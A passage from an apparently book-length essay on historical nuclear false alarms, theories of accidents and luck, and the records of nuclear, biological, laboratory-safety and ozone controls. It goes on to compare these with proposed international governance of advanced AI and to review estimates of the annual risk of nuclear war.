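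The best-known story about the alarm comes from Robert Gates, later defence secretary, but Odom's own notes have since raised doubts about it. Gates wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Brzezinski may have merged two alarms in his memory.

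Test software had somehow crossed into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says newspapers distorted the event when they reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter that there should be "no errors in such matters". Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote privately that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

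NORAD's computers constantly sent out routine messages reporting "000" missiles. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and command posts received reports of 2 missiles, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers made no sense as an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, and the sensors showed no missiles. After the alarm on 3 June, engineers changed the program to recognise the fault if it recurred. It recurred on 6 June, but the changed program did not immediately identify it, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

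### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

Soviet warning satellites went into service in 1982. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, they signalled a missile launch from Montana, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow where officers had to judge whether such warnings were genuine.

In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out the likely cause. The satellite watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that any rocket flame would stand out against the darkness of space. But around the equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up. High clouds over Montana then reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor, where it looked like the heat of a rocket. A year later the Soviet Union began using another satellite that watched from a different direction, since the same clouds could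 not reflect sunlight into both sensors.

Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He also had reason to distrust the warning system. *Nuclear Near Miss*, on Johnson's Russia List, says he spent most of his working time refining its software and knew it well. He reported the alert as a false alarm. He believed investigators later tried to blame him because they would otherwise have had to admit that the designers had rushed the system into service. RFE/RL reports that his superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him over paperwork.

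Petrov's reasoning was good, but it would not have exposed the false alarm at NORAD in 1979. That alarm showed an attack as large as a real one, so an officer who judged only by the size of the raid would have believed it.

The popular story that Petrov alone prevented a war probably overstates his power. Several levels of command stood between his bunker and any launch order, and the alarm was probably travelling up to the General Staff automatically while he was still deciding. Some specialists also think Soviet forces at that time would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before firing. But the National Security Archive (2025) has published a study in which the CIA attributes a launch-on-warning doctrine to the Soviet Union. If the CIA was right, a wrong report from Petrov would have mattered far more.

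### Able Archer, November 1983

Six weeks later the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) held Able Archer, an annual exercise to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Tensions were high that autumn because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard on 1 September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, reported that Moscow feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. The strongest official support for his account is a secret 1990 report by the US president's intelligence advisory board, which Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*. The board listed more than 36 Soviet reconnaissance flights, a halt to all other flying from 4 to 10 November, and helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to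 the units that would use them. It concluded that the Americans might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

On this account, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air force in Europe, prevented escalation. He saw the Soviet alert and decided not to raise the American alert level in response. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody in Washington had told him that Soviet leaders might be afraid.

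Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, uses the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies to reach a very different conclusion. He traces the claim of a near-war to Gordievsky's recollections, which later authors repeated and cited to one another. Gordievsky had attributed the alarm to a KGB warning project called RYaN, but Miles shows that it was still a research project in 1983 and that its managers did not settle their list of 292 warning signs until 1986. A spy for East Germany at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met on 15 November, four days after the exercise, and discussed only domestic matters. The Warsaw Pact alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, when a frightened commander would have kept it going.

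These findings make it very unlikely that Soviet leaders were preparing to strike first. They are weaker evidence about the forces in Germany and Poland. In a reply to Perroots, two senior CIA officials denied that war had been close but called the Soviet air alert worrisome. They warned that another officer in Perroots's place might have recommended an American alert with "serious escalatory consequences". The KGB's archives remain closed, and historians disagree even about the exercise's dates. A British intelligence report says it started on 2 November, which a letter in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) calls a mistake.

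Even a mistaken belief in a close call can affect policy. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, notes that President Reagan thought the Soviet fear was real, and that this was partly why he sought steadier relations with Moscow.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Officers at a Russian radar station in Olenegorsk thought its height and range matched those of a submarine-launched American Trident missile. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), but nobody had told the radar crew.

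The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. The BBC's *Somebody perhaps decided to test us* (2026) quotes Peter Pry, a former CIA official, calling it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Pavel Podvig, who helped to explain Petrov's alarm, disagrees. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) reports that officials in Moscow soon recognised the error and stood down.

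Pry's description is hard to defend when the 1995 incident is compared with the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Russia and the United States were on fairly good terms in 1995, and the radar had detected only one rocket. But the case shows how serious the effects of an ordinary clerical failure can be. A notice failed to reach the right people, and within minutes of the rocket's detection a head of state had the means of ordering a nuclear attack in front of him.

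### Where the safeguards were

| Incident | What failed | What stopped it | Kind of safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | A captain took signals for an attack | A second senior officer, and perhaps a blocked stairway | Personal judgement and chance, or a rule, depending on the version |
| NORAD, 1979 | Test software reached live screens | Officers compared the screens with satellites and radars | Machine check, required by procedure |
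| Petrov, 1983 | A satellite sensor took sunlight for missiles | The duty officer doubted the warning, and his superiors agreed | Personal judgement, in a post that called for it |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Each side misread the other's precautions | An American officer did not match the Soviet alert | Personal judgement without guidance, if there was danger at all |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A launch notice never reached the radar crew | Officials reassessed the track within minutes | Ordinary procedure |

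None of these five incidents clearly contains a hero who disobeyed, though popular accounts favour that story. Arkhipov was entitled to speak, and Petrov's job was to decide whether warnings were real. Perroots comes closest, since a commander usually responds in kind when the other side goes on alert, but he too acted within his authority.

A computer fault caused the 1979 false alarm, and sensors that did not share the fault helped officers end it. Brown concluded that the people reading the data were the essential safeguard. In the 1980s the Soviet Union instead relied more on automation, with a system called Perimeter. If contact with the leadership was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the whole missile force. Blair, the historian of American launch procedures, was uneasy that so few people were in charge of so much automation.

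Post, Slovic and McDermott write in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* that the ultimate constraint has been leaders who kept their cool in a crisis. That fits Kennedy and Khrushchev, but it fits the false alarms less well. Officers far below the president dismissed the American alarms, and Petrov dismissed his, before any leader had to choose. The false alarms are therefore weak evidence about how a president would behave in the last seven minutes of the launch timeline.

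The close calls are also weaker evidence of human skill than they appear. Every warning of nuclear attack so far has been false, so an official who dismissed every alarm without looking at a screen would have a perfect record. Testing whether people can tell real attacks from false alarms requires experiments that simulate both.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Two schools of thought about dangerous technology explain such incidents differently. The sociologist Charles Perrow founded one of them with *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in the long run in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. Tight coupling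 means that events follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to correct a mistake before it does serious harm, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple enough for its operators to see what has gone wrong. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

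On this view, extra safety devices do not necessarily help, because each one adds parts that can interact, and people who trust the backup may take less care.

High-reliability theory grew out of work in the 1980s by Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which had few disasters despite the danger of the work. In these organisations, leaders put safety first, more than one person or device checked each important step, and junior staff could halt an operation. Staff drilled constantly and learned from small mistakes before large ones happened. Other scholars concluded from this work that good organisation can make up for dangerous technology.

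Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Both were consistent with there having been no accidental wars, so he compared their predictions about smaller failures. If the optimists are right, the records should show few dangerous incidents, backups that caught them, and organisations that learned honestly from them. If Perrow is right, the records should show strange combinations of faults, backups that caused trouble of their own, and organisations that protected their reputations. Sagan expected the optimists to do well, because few organisations had more money, discipline or reason to be careful than Strategic Air Command.

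Scott Sagan found many more incidents than the public knew of, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alert to set off the wrong alarm, which sent nuclear-armed fighters into the air. The pilots believed that war had started. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

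Three days later a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. Operators had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon and confused them. The warning ended only when nothing exploded at the predicted time. Test material had thus already been mistaken for an attack seventeen years before the false alarm of 1979.

Sagan's most telling example is a precaution against false alarms that could have caused a very convincing one. In the 1960s the air force kept a bomber armed with hydrogen bombs circling over Thule in Greenland, so that its crew could confirm whether the warning radar there was still standing if communications failed. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been,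 commanders would have lost the radar and the bomber together, just as they would in the first minutes of a Soviet attack.

Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory much better than its rival. He added politics to the theory, arguing that officials who report a mistake harm their own careers and their service, so they tend to blame a cheap chip or a careless technician and leave the design alone. Petrov's reprimand suggests that the Soviet forces did the same.

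La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had described how some organisations achieve good records, and had never promised that accidents could be eliminated. The people running the warning system also learned some things. After 1979 NORAD stopped connecting test computers to the live system without notice, and it launched no fighters in 1980. That June the Joint Chiefs told commanders to confirm a computer's warning before moving any forces. Sagan gives strong evidence that errors will keep occurring in such a system, but weaker evidence that one would get past every check, as an accidental war would require.

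### Luck, design and survival

Weiner (2023) describes a common assumption that deterrence "fails safe", meaning that when something goes wrong, calmer people prevail and the default is not to launch. The alternative is that the world has avoided nuclear war by luck. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, has made the fullest case for luck. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that governments, especially France's, are overconfident about controlling nuclear crises, and that this overconfidence is itself dangerous.

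Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, defines luck, roughly, as the absence of an unwanted nuclear explosion for reasons outside the controls, or because one of the controls broke down. The blocked stairway on B-59 counts as luck under this definition, but the satellites and radars that contradicted NORAD's screens do not, because engineers built them for that purpose.

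Many cases fall between the two. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Several safety devices failed on one of them, and a single switch prevented the explosion. A defender of the design can point out that the switch worked, while Pelopidas's side can answer that no engineer meant everything to depend on it.

Among those who credit deterrence and design, Brown replies that the system corrects its errors before they spread. Peter Huessy, a defender of the land-based missile force, makes a similar point in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, citing a Senate inquiry as proof that the NORAD alarms did not nearly cause a war. Miles argues that leaders on both sides knew a nuclear war would be a disaster for them, so officers doubted any sign that the enemy had begun one. The General Staff accepted Petrov's word straight away, which Miles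 takes as proof that it did not expect an attack. Torigian agrees that this response may reveal more about stability than Able Archer does. Able Archer was a routine exercise and therefore a weak provocation, so the fact that it did not start a war shows little about how easily a stronger provocation could have.

The third reply is that the world's survival is strong evidence against the most frightening accounts of close calls, but barely helps to distinguish a worrying level of risk from a modest one. If there had been ten close calls, each with an even chance of ending in war, the chance of surviving them all would have been 1 in 1,024, so accounts that imply such odds are probably exaggerated. At a 5 per cent chance each, the world would survive all ten about 60 per cent of the time, and at 1 per cent, about 90 per cent of the time.

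Survivorship complicates this argument. Nobody would be left to study a nuclear war that killed everyone, so historians can only find a past without such a war, however likely one was. The size of this effect depends on how many wars would leave no survivors. Let *w* be the chance of war over the period and *d* the share of wars that nobody survives. Among possible histories with survivors, the proportion without a war is (1 − *w*) / (1 − *wd*). If *w* is 50 per cent and every war kills everyone, this proportion is 100 per cent, and a peaceful past is no evidence that war was unlikely. If only one war in ten kills everyone, it is about 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected without survivorship. Since most conceivable nuclear wars would leave survivors, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is still evidence about the risk, at least for those wars.

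Secrecy is probably the larger problem. The submarine captains hid the B-59 incident for almost 40 years. The public learned only in 2012 that NORAD had a third false alarm in the spring of 1980. A later National Security Archive release showed that in October 1979 a radar in Oregon had mistaken an object in space for a submarine-launched missile. In 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's own account, from a history it had already published. Little is public about any close calls in China, India, Pakistan or North Korea. Hidden cases would raise the count of close calls, but new documents can also make a known case look less dangerous, as the East European archives did for Able Archer.

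There are good arguments for crediting both luck and design with preventing nuclear war. The design worked best against large false alarms when tension was low. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that low tension made officers sceptical from the start in 1979. The alarms in tense times were small, with one missile reported in October 1962 and five in September 1983. No known incident has combined a convincing false warning of an all-out attack with a crisis in which leaders already expected one. Sagan thought officers in such a crisis might have launched their bombers or done something worse, and nothing in the record rules that out.

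## Treaties and safety rules that held or failed

Officers decide how to respond to a false alarm, but governments decide how many states have missiles, how many missiles each state has, and who may inspect them. Governments have tried to limit nuclear weapons since 1946 and to control other dangers over the same decades, with very different results.

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt at international control of nuclear weapons came in June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would be able to inspect any country, and no great power would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working.

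The Soviet Union answered that the Americans should destroy their bombs first and that the veto must stay. Both sides had reasonable fears. Baruch's sequence required the Soviet Union to give up its own bomb project and open its territory while its rival still had a monopoly. The Americans, under the Soviet proposal, would have to disarm before anyone could check what was happening inside the closed Soviet Union. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan.

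### Inspections and the spread of the bomb

By 1963 there were four nuclear powers. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes President Kennedy's warning that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. The actual number in 1975 was six or seven, depending on whether one counts Israel's undeclared weapons, and today it is nine.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons promised to pursue disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire such weapons, in return for access to civil nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 member states, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

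Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civil nuclear plants are not supplying weapons programmes. This is feasible because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, add that even tiny traces of these materials can expose secret work. They call the agency's record extraordinarily successful, apart from its failure to detect Iraq's programme in the late 1980s, and say North Korea is the only violator whose programme it could not help to reverse. Iraq had hidden its work at undeclared sites, where inspectors did not go. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency's members drew up a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit such sites and take samples.

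The treaty's effect is hard to judge. Kennedy gave his warning to win support for a ban on nuclear tests, so it is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. Many states also had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons. American alliances protected West Germany and Japan, and American pressure helped end weapons projects in South Korea and Taiwan. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. But a state can more easily go without the bomb if inspectors can show that its neighbours are doing the same, and an alliance cannot provide that assurance about neighbours outside it.

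Inspections provide less assurance now than they did a few years ago. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared to the agency but has never let it inspect. The strikes left inspectors knowing less than before, though someone who thinks Iran was close to a bomb could call them enforcement. Other governments may also have concluded from the strikes that inspections offer no protection. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warns that influential people, including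 some world leaders, now recommend nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

In May 2026 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference became the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the failure largely to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. The five recognised nuclear powers, which disagreed about much else, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their own arsenals. A reference to human control over nuclear weapons was also dropped from the draft. The treaty's legal obligations remain in force, according to the United Nations record of the meeting, but the next conference is not until 2031.

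### Fewer warheads, and then no limits

In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which they update for the Federation of American Scientists, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate that the world's stock of nuclear warheads fell by 83 per cent, from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026. They add that most of the fall happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit more recent agreements.

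The end of the Cold War left both sides with far more nuclear weapons than they could use. Treaties mostly limited missiles, bombers and submarines, which satellites can count, and let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases to check details that satellites could not see. Some large cuts needed no treaty. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, though neither side had inspectors to confirm it.

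A smaller arsenal makes the worst war less destructive, but not necessarily less likely. The likelihood of war depends more on rivalry, warning time and alert levels. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 2,100 warheads are still ready for use at short notice.

The treaties have since ended. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002, and in 2019 it left the treaty banning medium-range land-based missiles after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Its main limits were 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each side, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. The treaty had been failing for years. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the two governments stopped exchanging data on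 their forces in 2023, after Russia suspended its participation during the war in Ukraine.

Russia said that it would respect the limits as long as the United States did. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) mentions no timetable for it and no plans for arms control talks.

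China's rise has made agreement harder. Donald Trump wants a treaty that includes China, which has about 620 warheads, while Russia and the United States each have around 4,000 available for use. China refuses, saying its arsenal is much smaller. Two countries with roughly equal arsenals can make equal cuts, but there is no equally obvious formula for three countries with unequal ones. Equal ceilings would leave China room to build up, and equal percentage cuts would keep its arsenal permanently smaller than the other two.

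Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the number of usable warheads rose by about 130 during 2025, and SIPRI expects the total, which includes retired warheads, to start rising too. This supports the claim that political progress can be reversed, though the rise so far is small compared with the fall of about 58,000 warheads since 1986.

### Smallpox as a disease and as a weapon

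Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against it in 1958, and the World Health Organization began an intensified effort in 1967 under an American doctor, D. A. Henderson.

The smallpox virus was an unusually good target for eradication. It infected only people, so animals could not reintroduce it. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a distinctive rash, so health workers could find cases by showing villagers a photograph. Survivors were immune. The vaccine was cheap, and freeze-drying let it survive tropical heat. The campaign at first tried to vaccinate most of each country's population, but its staff then learned that they could stop an outbreak with far fewer doses by finding each case quickly and vaccinating the people around it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

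Eradicating smallpox served everyone's interests. Rich countries that paid for the campaign could stop vaccinating their own people, and no government had to accept a disadvantage against a rival. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supplied money and staff, while each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other.

Yet in those same years the Soviet Union was developing smallpox as a weapon. After signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or stockpiling such weapons, it expanded its secret programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that also made drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, wrote after moving to the United States that the programme produced smallpox by the ton. Eradication had made the virus a better weapon because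 people were no longer being vaccinated.

The convention did little to stop this because it has no inspectorate (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). Inspectors would also have had a harder job than the IAEA's, because the fermenters that grow bacteria for a weapon can grow them for a vaccine, and a programme can start from a sample that fits in a test tube. When anthrax spores from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected otherwise but could not prove it. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted it existed in 1992. Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial secrets.

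### Escapes from laboratories

Pathogens also escape from people who mean no harm. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, smallpox from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked on the floor above. The virus that causes SARS, a severe lung disease, infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing within a year after the 2003 epidemic ended. In Beijing it spread outside the laboratory and killed one person. An influenza strain that had vanished in the 1950s returned in 1977 and spread around the world. Its genes had hardly changed in twenty years, so many researchers suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Whether Covid-19 began in a laboratory remains in dispute.

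Governments learned something from Parker's death. Laboratories around the world destroyed their smallpox samples or gave them up, and only two, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep the virus. This was possible because almost nobody still needed live smallpox. But thousands of laboratories have good reasons to study other dangerous pathogens, and they work under national rules that differ widely. An escape can look like a natural outbreak, and a laboratory that reports one damages its own reputation, much as air force officers damaged theirs by reporting mistakes with nuclear weapons. The laboratory also benefits from its research, while most of the people an escape would endanger don't work there.

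### The ozone layer

The ozone layer shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift upwards, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

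The original Montreal Protocol only required countries to halve CFC production. As the evidence improved, governments tightened it into a complete phase-out. The protocol restricts trade with non-members, and a fund pays the extra costs of poorer members. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls. According to a 2022 UN scientific assessment, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

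A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. Cheating was also hard to hide. In 2018, scientists measuring the air reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

Governments could protect the ozone layer by making a few companies change a product, so they did not have to wait for people to feel guilty about using spray cans. Fossil fuels have far more producers and users, and replacing them costs much more. Savulescu and Persson's explanation of why people fail to act on climate change should also apply to spray cans, since each can did only an undetectable share of the damage. Human moral psychology was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

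### What made control easier

| Case | Who must cooperate | Can outsiders see violations? | Substitute | Who gains from control | Time to learn | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | All countries, with few opponents | Yes, from the rash | Cheap vaccine | Everyone | Yes, between outbreaks | Eradicated, with two official stocks |
| Ozone layer | A few manufacturers | Yes, in the air | Affordable gases | Everyone | Yes, slow damage | Recovering |
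| Spread of nuclear weapons | States able to make bomb material | Usually, from traces | Alliances, civil nuclear power | Most states | Yes, as after Iraq | Nine owners, weaker inspections |
| American and Russian arsenals | Two states, now perhaps three | Yes for missiles, less for warheads | Smaller arsenals that still deter | Both sides, if cuts are equal | Some, after crises | Deep cuts kept, limits gone |
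| Baruch Plan | Two main powers | Not in a closed country | None | Unequal, since one side had a lead | Little | Failed in 1946 |
| Biological weapons | Any state with laboratories | Rarely | Other weapons | Everyone, but secret cheats may gain more | Little, because of secrecy | Ban in force, no inspectorate |
| Laboratory safety | Thousands of laboratories | Rarely | Few for live-pathogen research | The public, while laboratories pay | Yes, if staff report accidents | Uneven national rules |
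| Advanced AI | Few leading developers, many users | Large data centres yes, copies no | Weaker or slower systems | Safety is shared, a lead is private | Uncertain | Unsettled |

Visibility seems to matter more than the number of participants. Nearly every country helped end smallpox and CFCs, whereas the Baruch Plan failed even though it had only two main powers to satisfy. But a treaty can fail even when visibility is good. The United States and Russia could still count each other's silos from space after 2023, yet they let New START lapse because they no longer agreed on its value.

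These cases are few, and they are unrepresentative because they are famous for striking success or failure. Several conditions usually changed together, so nobody can work out how much each contributed. The conditions are more useful for identifying likely difficulties than for predicting results.

### The nuclear model for AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, have both suggested an international agency for AI like the IAEA. Klyman and Piliero find that advanced AI resembles nuclear weapons in one important way. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model needs large numbers of specialised chips, which few organisations have enough of. In 2024 they estimated that the United States and China had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. If those two countries agreed on controls, the rest of the world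 would find it hard to build the most advanced systems on its own.

Nuclear technology and AI are less alike once the system is built. A reactor can produce electricity without anyone making bomb-grade material, so inspectors can check for that material. AI has no such dividing line between peaceful and dangerous uses, since a model that helps chemists design drugs may also help someone make a nerve agent. Anyone can copy a released model, while moving a reactor across a border is much more conspicuous. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a released model's safeguards by training it further. Private companies also develop most AI models. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models built by firms in 2023 and two built by governments.

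Afina and Lewis reach a similar conclusion because software leaves no equivalent of radioactive traces. They would rather copy drug regulation, with audits and a gradual release of new products. Klyman and Piliero suggest rules about behaviour, like the American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for how ships manoeuvred near one another without limiting how many ships either side could have. A similar agreement for AI might require states to warn one another of dangerous incidents or very large training runs. They add that the United States shared its coded locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, because each side was safer if the other's weapons were secure.

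Their objections apply most strongly to models already in public hands. They are weaker against controls on building new models, because governments could count chips and inspect data centres. In that respect, frontier AI resembles nuclear technology, while models already released are more like biology. These controls would have to work before a dangerous model is released, and they would become less useful as better methods let developers achieve the same results with fewer chips.

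The nuclear agreements also took a long time. The NPT came into force twenty-five years after Hiroshima, and inspectors improved their methods only after the shock of Iraq. In 2023 Afina and Lewis saw no hard evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI and warned against moving too fast to control it. But *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), in Arms Control Today, cites a warning from leading technologists that they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress so much that no one could control the results. If the technologists are right, governments will have much less than twenty-five years to agree on controls.

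An AI regime that worked as well as the nuclear one might still be too weak. The nuclear regime allowed nine states to acquire the bomb, and the world has survived because none of them has used one in war since 1945. If a single misaligned superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, an AI regime would fail completely if it allowed even one.

### What a mixed record supports

The record does not support general distrust of institutions. In the 1970s the same Soviet government helped to eradicate smallpox, negotiated limits on its missiles and broke the ban on biological weapons. Its character alone would not have predicted all three. Differences in its incentives and its chance of being caught explain its behaviour better.

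Controls on nuclear weapons have partly worked. Governments have limited the weapons' spread and dismantled most of the warheads, but the danger remains, and they are now allowing some of this progress to be undone. That is a good reason to worry, but it does not prove that people cannot safely hold such weapons for long.

The conditions for controlling AI suggest that institutions with a poor record on nuclear weapons are unlikely to do better with AI, though advocates of building it soon may hope they will. Developers can gain by moving first, copies are easy to hide, and one mistake might leave no time to learn from it. Governments have done worst on problems like these. Their failures with biological weapons and laboratory safety are therefore at least as strong a reason not to trust them to manage the arrival of superintelligence as not to trust them with nuclear arsenals.

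## Estimates of nuclear risk and models of when to accept AI risk

Whether to build advanced AI soon depends partly on how much danger each year of waiting brings. Nuclear wars are too rare for researchers to estimate their yearly chance by counting past cases, so they have broken the path to war into steps, some of which have happened before, or asked forecasters for their judgement.

### Counting incidents

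The crudest way to estimate the annual probability of nuclear war is to divide the number of nuclear wars by the number of years. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) count the Second World War, which became nuclear in its last days, as one nuclear war in 72 years, or about 1.4 per cent a year. They reject this estimate because only one country had the bomb in 1945 and could use it without fear of retaliation. The danger also changes with politics, and the calculation ignores near misses.

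In 2008 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, found a way to use some of the near misses. He took a single route to full-scale war, a crisis over Cuba like the one in 1962, and multiplied four numbers:

yearly rate of triggering events × chance that one becomes a crisis × chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use × chance that nuclear use becomes full-scale war

In *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2012) bases his estimate of how often a Cuban crisis should occur on three possible triggers in fifty years: American missiles in Turkey, Ronald Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Three triggers in fifty years is a rate of 6 per cent a year. One of the three led to a crisis, so he puts the chance that a trigger leads to a crisis at one third. Together, these figures imply a Cuban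 crisis about once in fifty years.

Hellman had no historical count for the last two steps, so for the first of them he looked at what people in the White House thought in 1962. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about one in a hundred. Hellman gave Bundy's view less weight because Bundy had not known about the nuclear torpedoes or the battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. He settled on 10 to 50 per cent, and used the same range for the last step. The low values give an annual risk of 0.02 per cent and the high ones 0.5 per cent.

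Hellman calls this range a lower bound because it leaves out every other route to war. It is a lower bound only if his figures for the Cuban route are about right. Two of those figures are judgements, and the other two depend on three events. Baum and colleagues point out that if history had gone slightly differently, there might have been none, or six.

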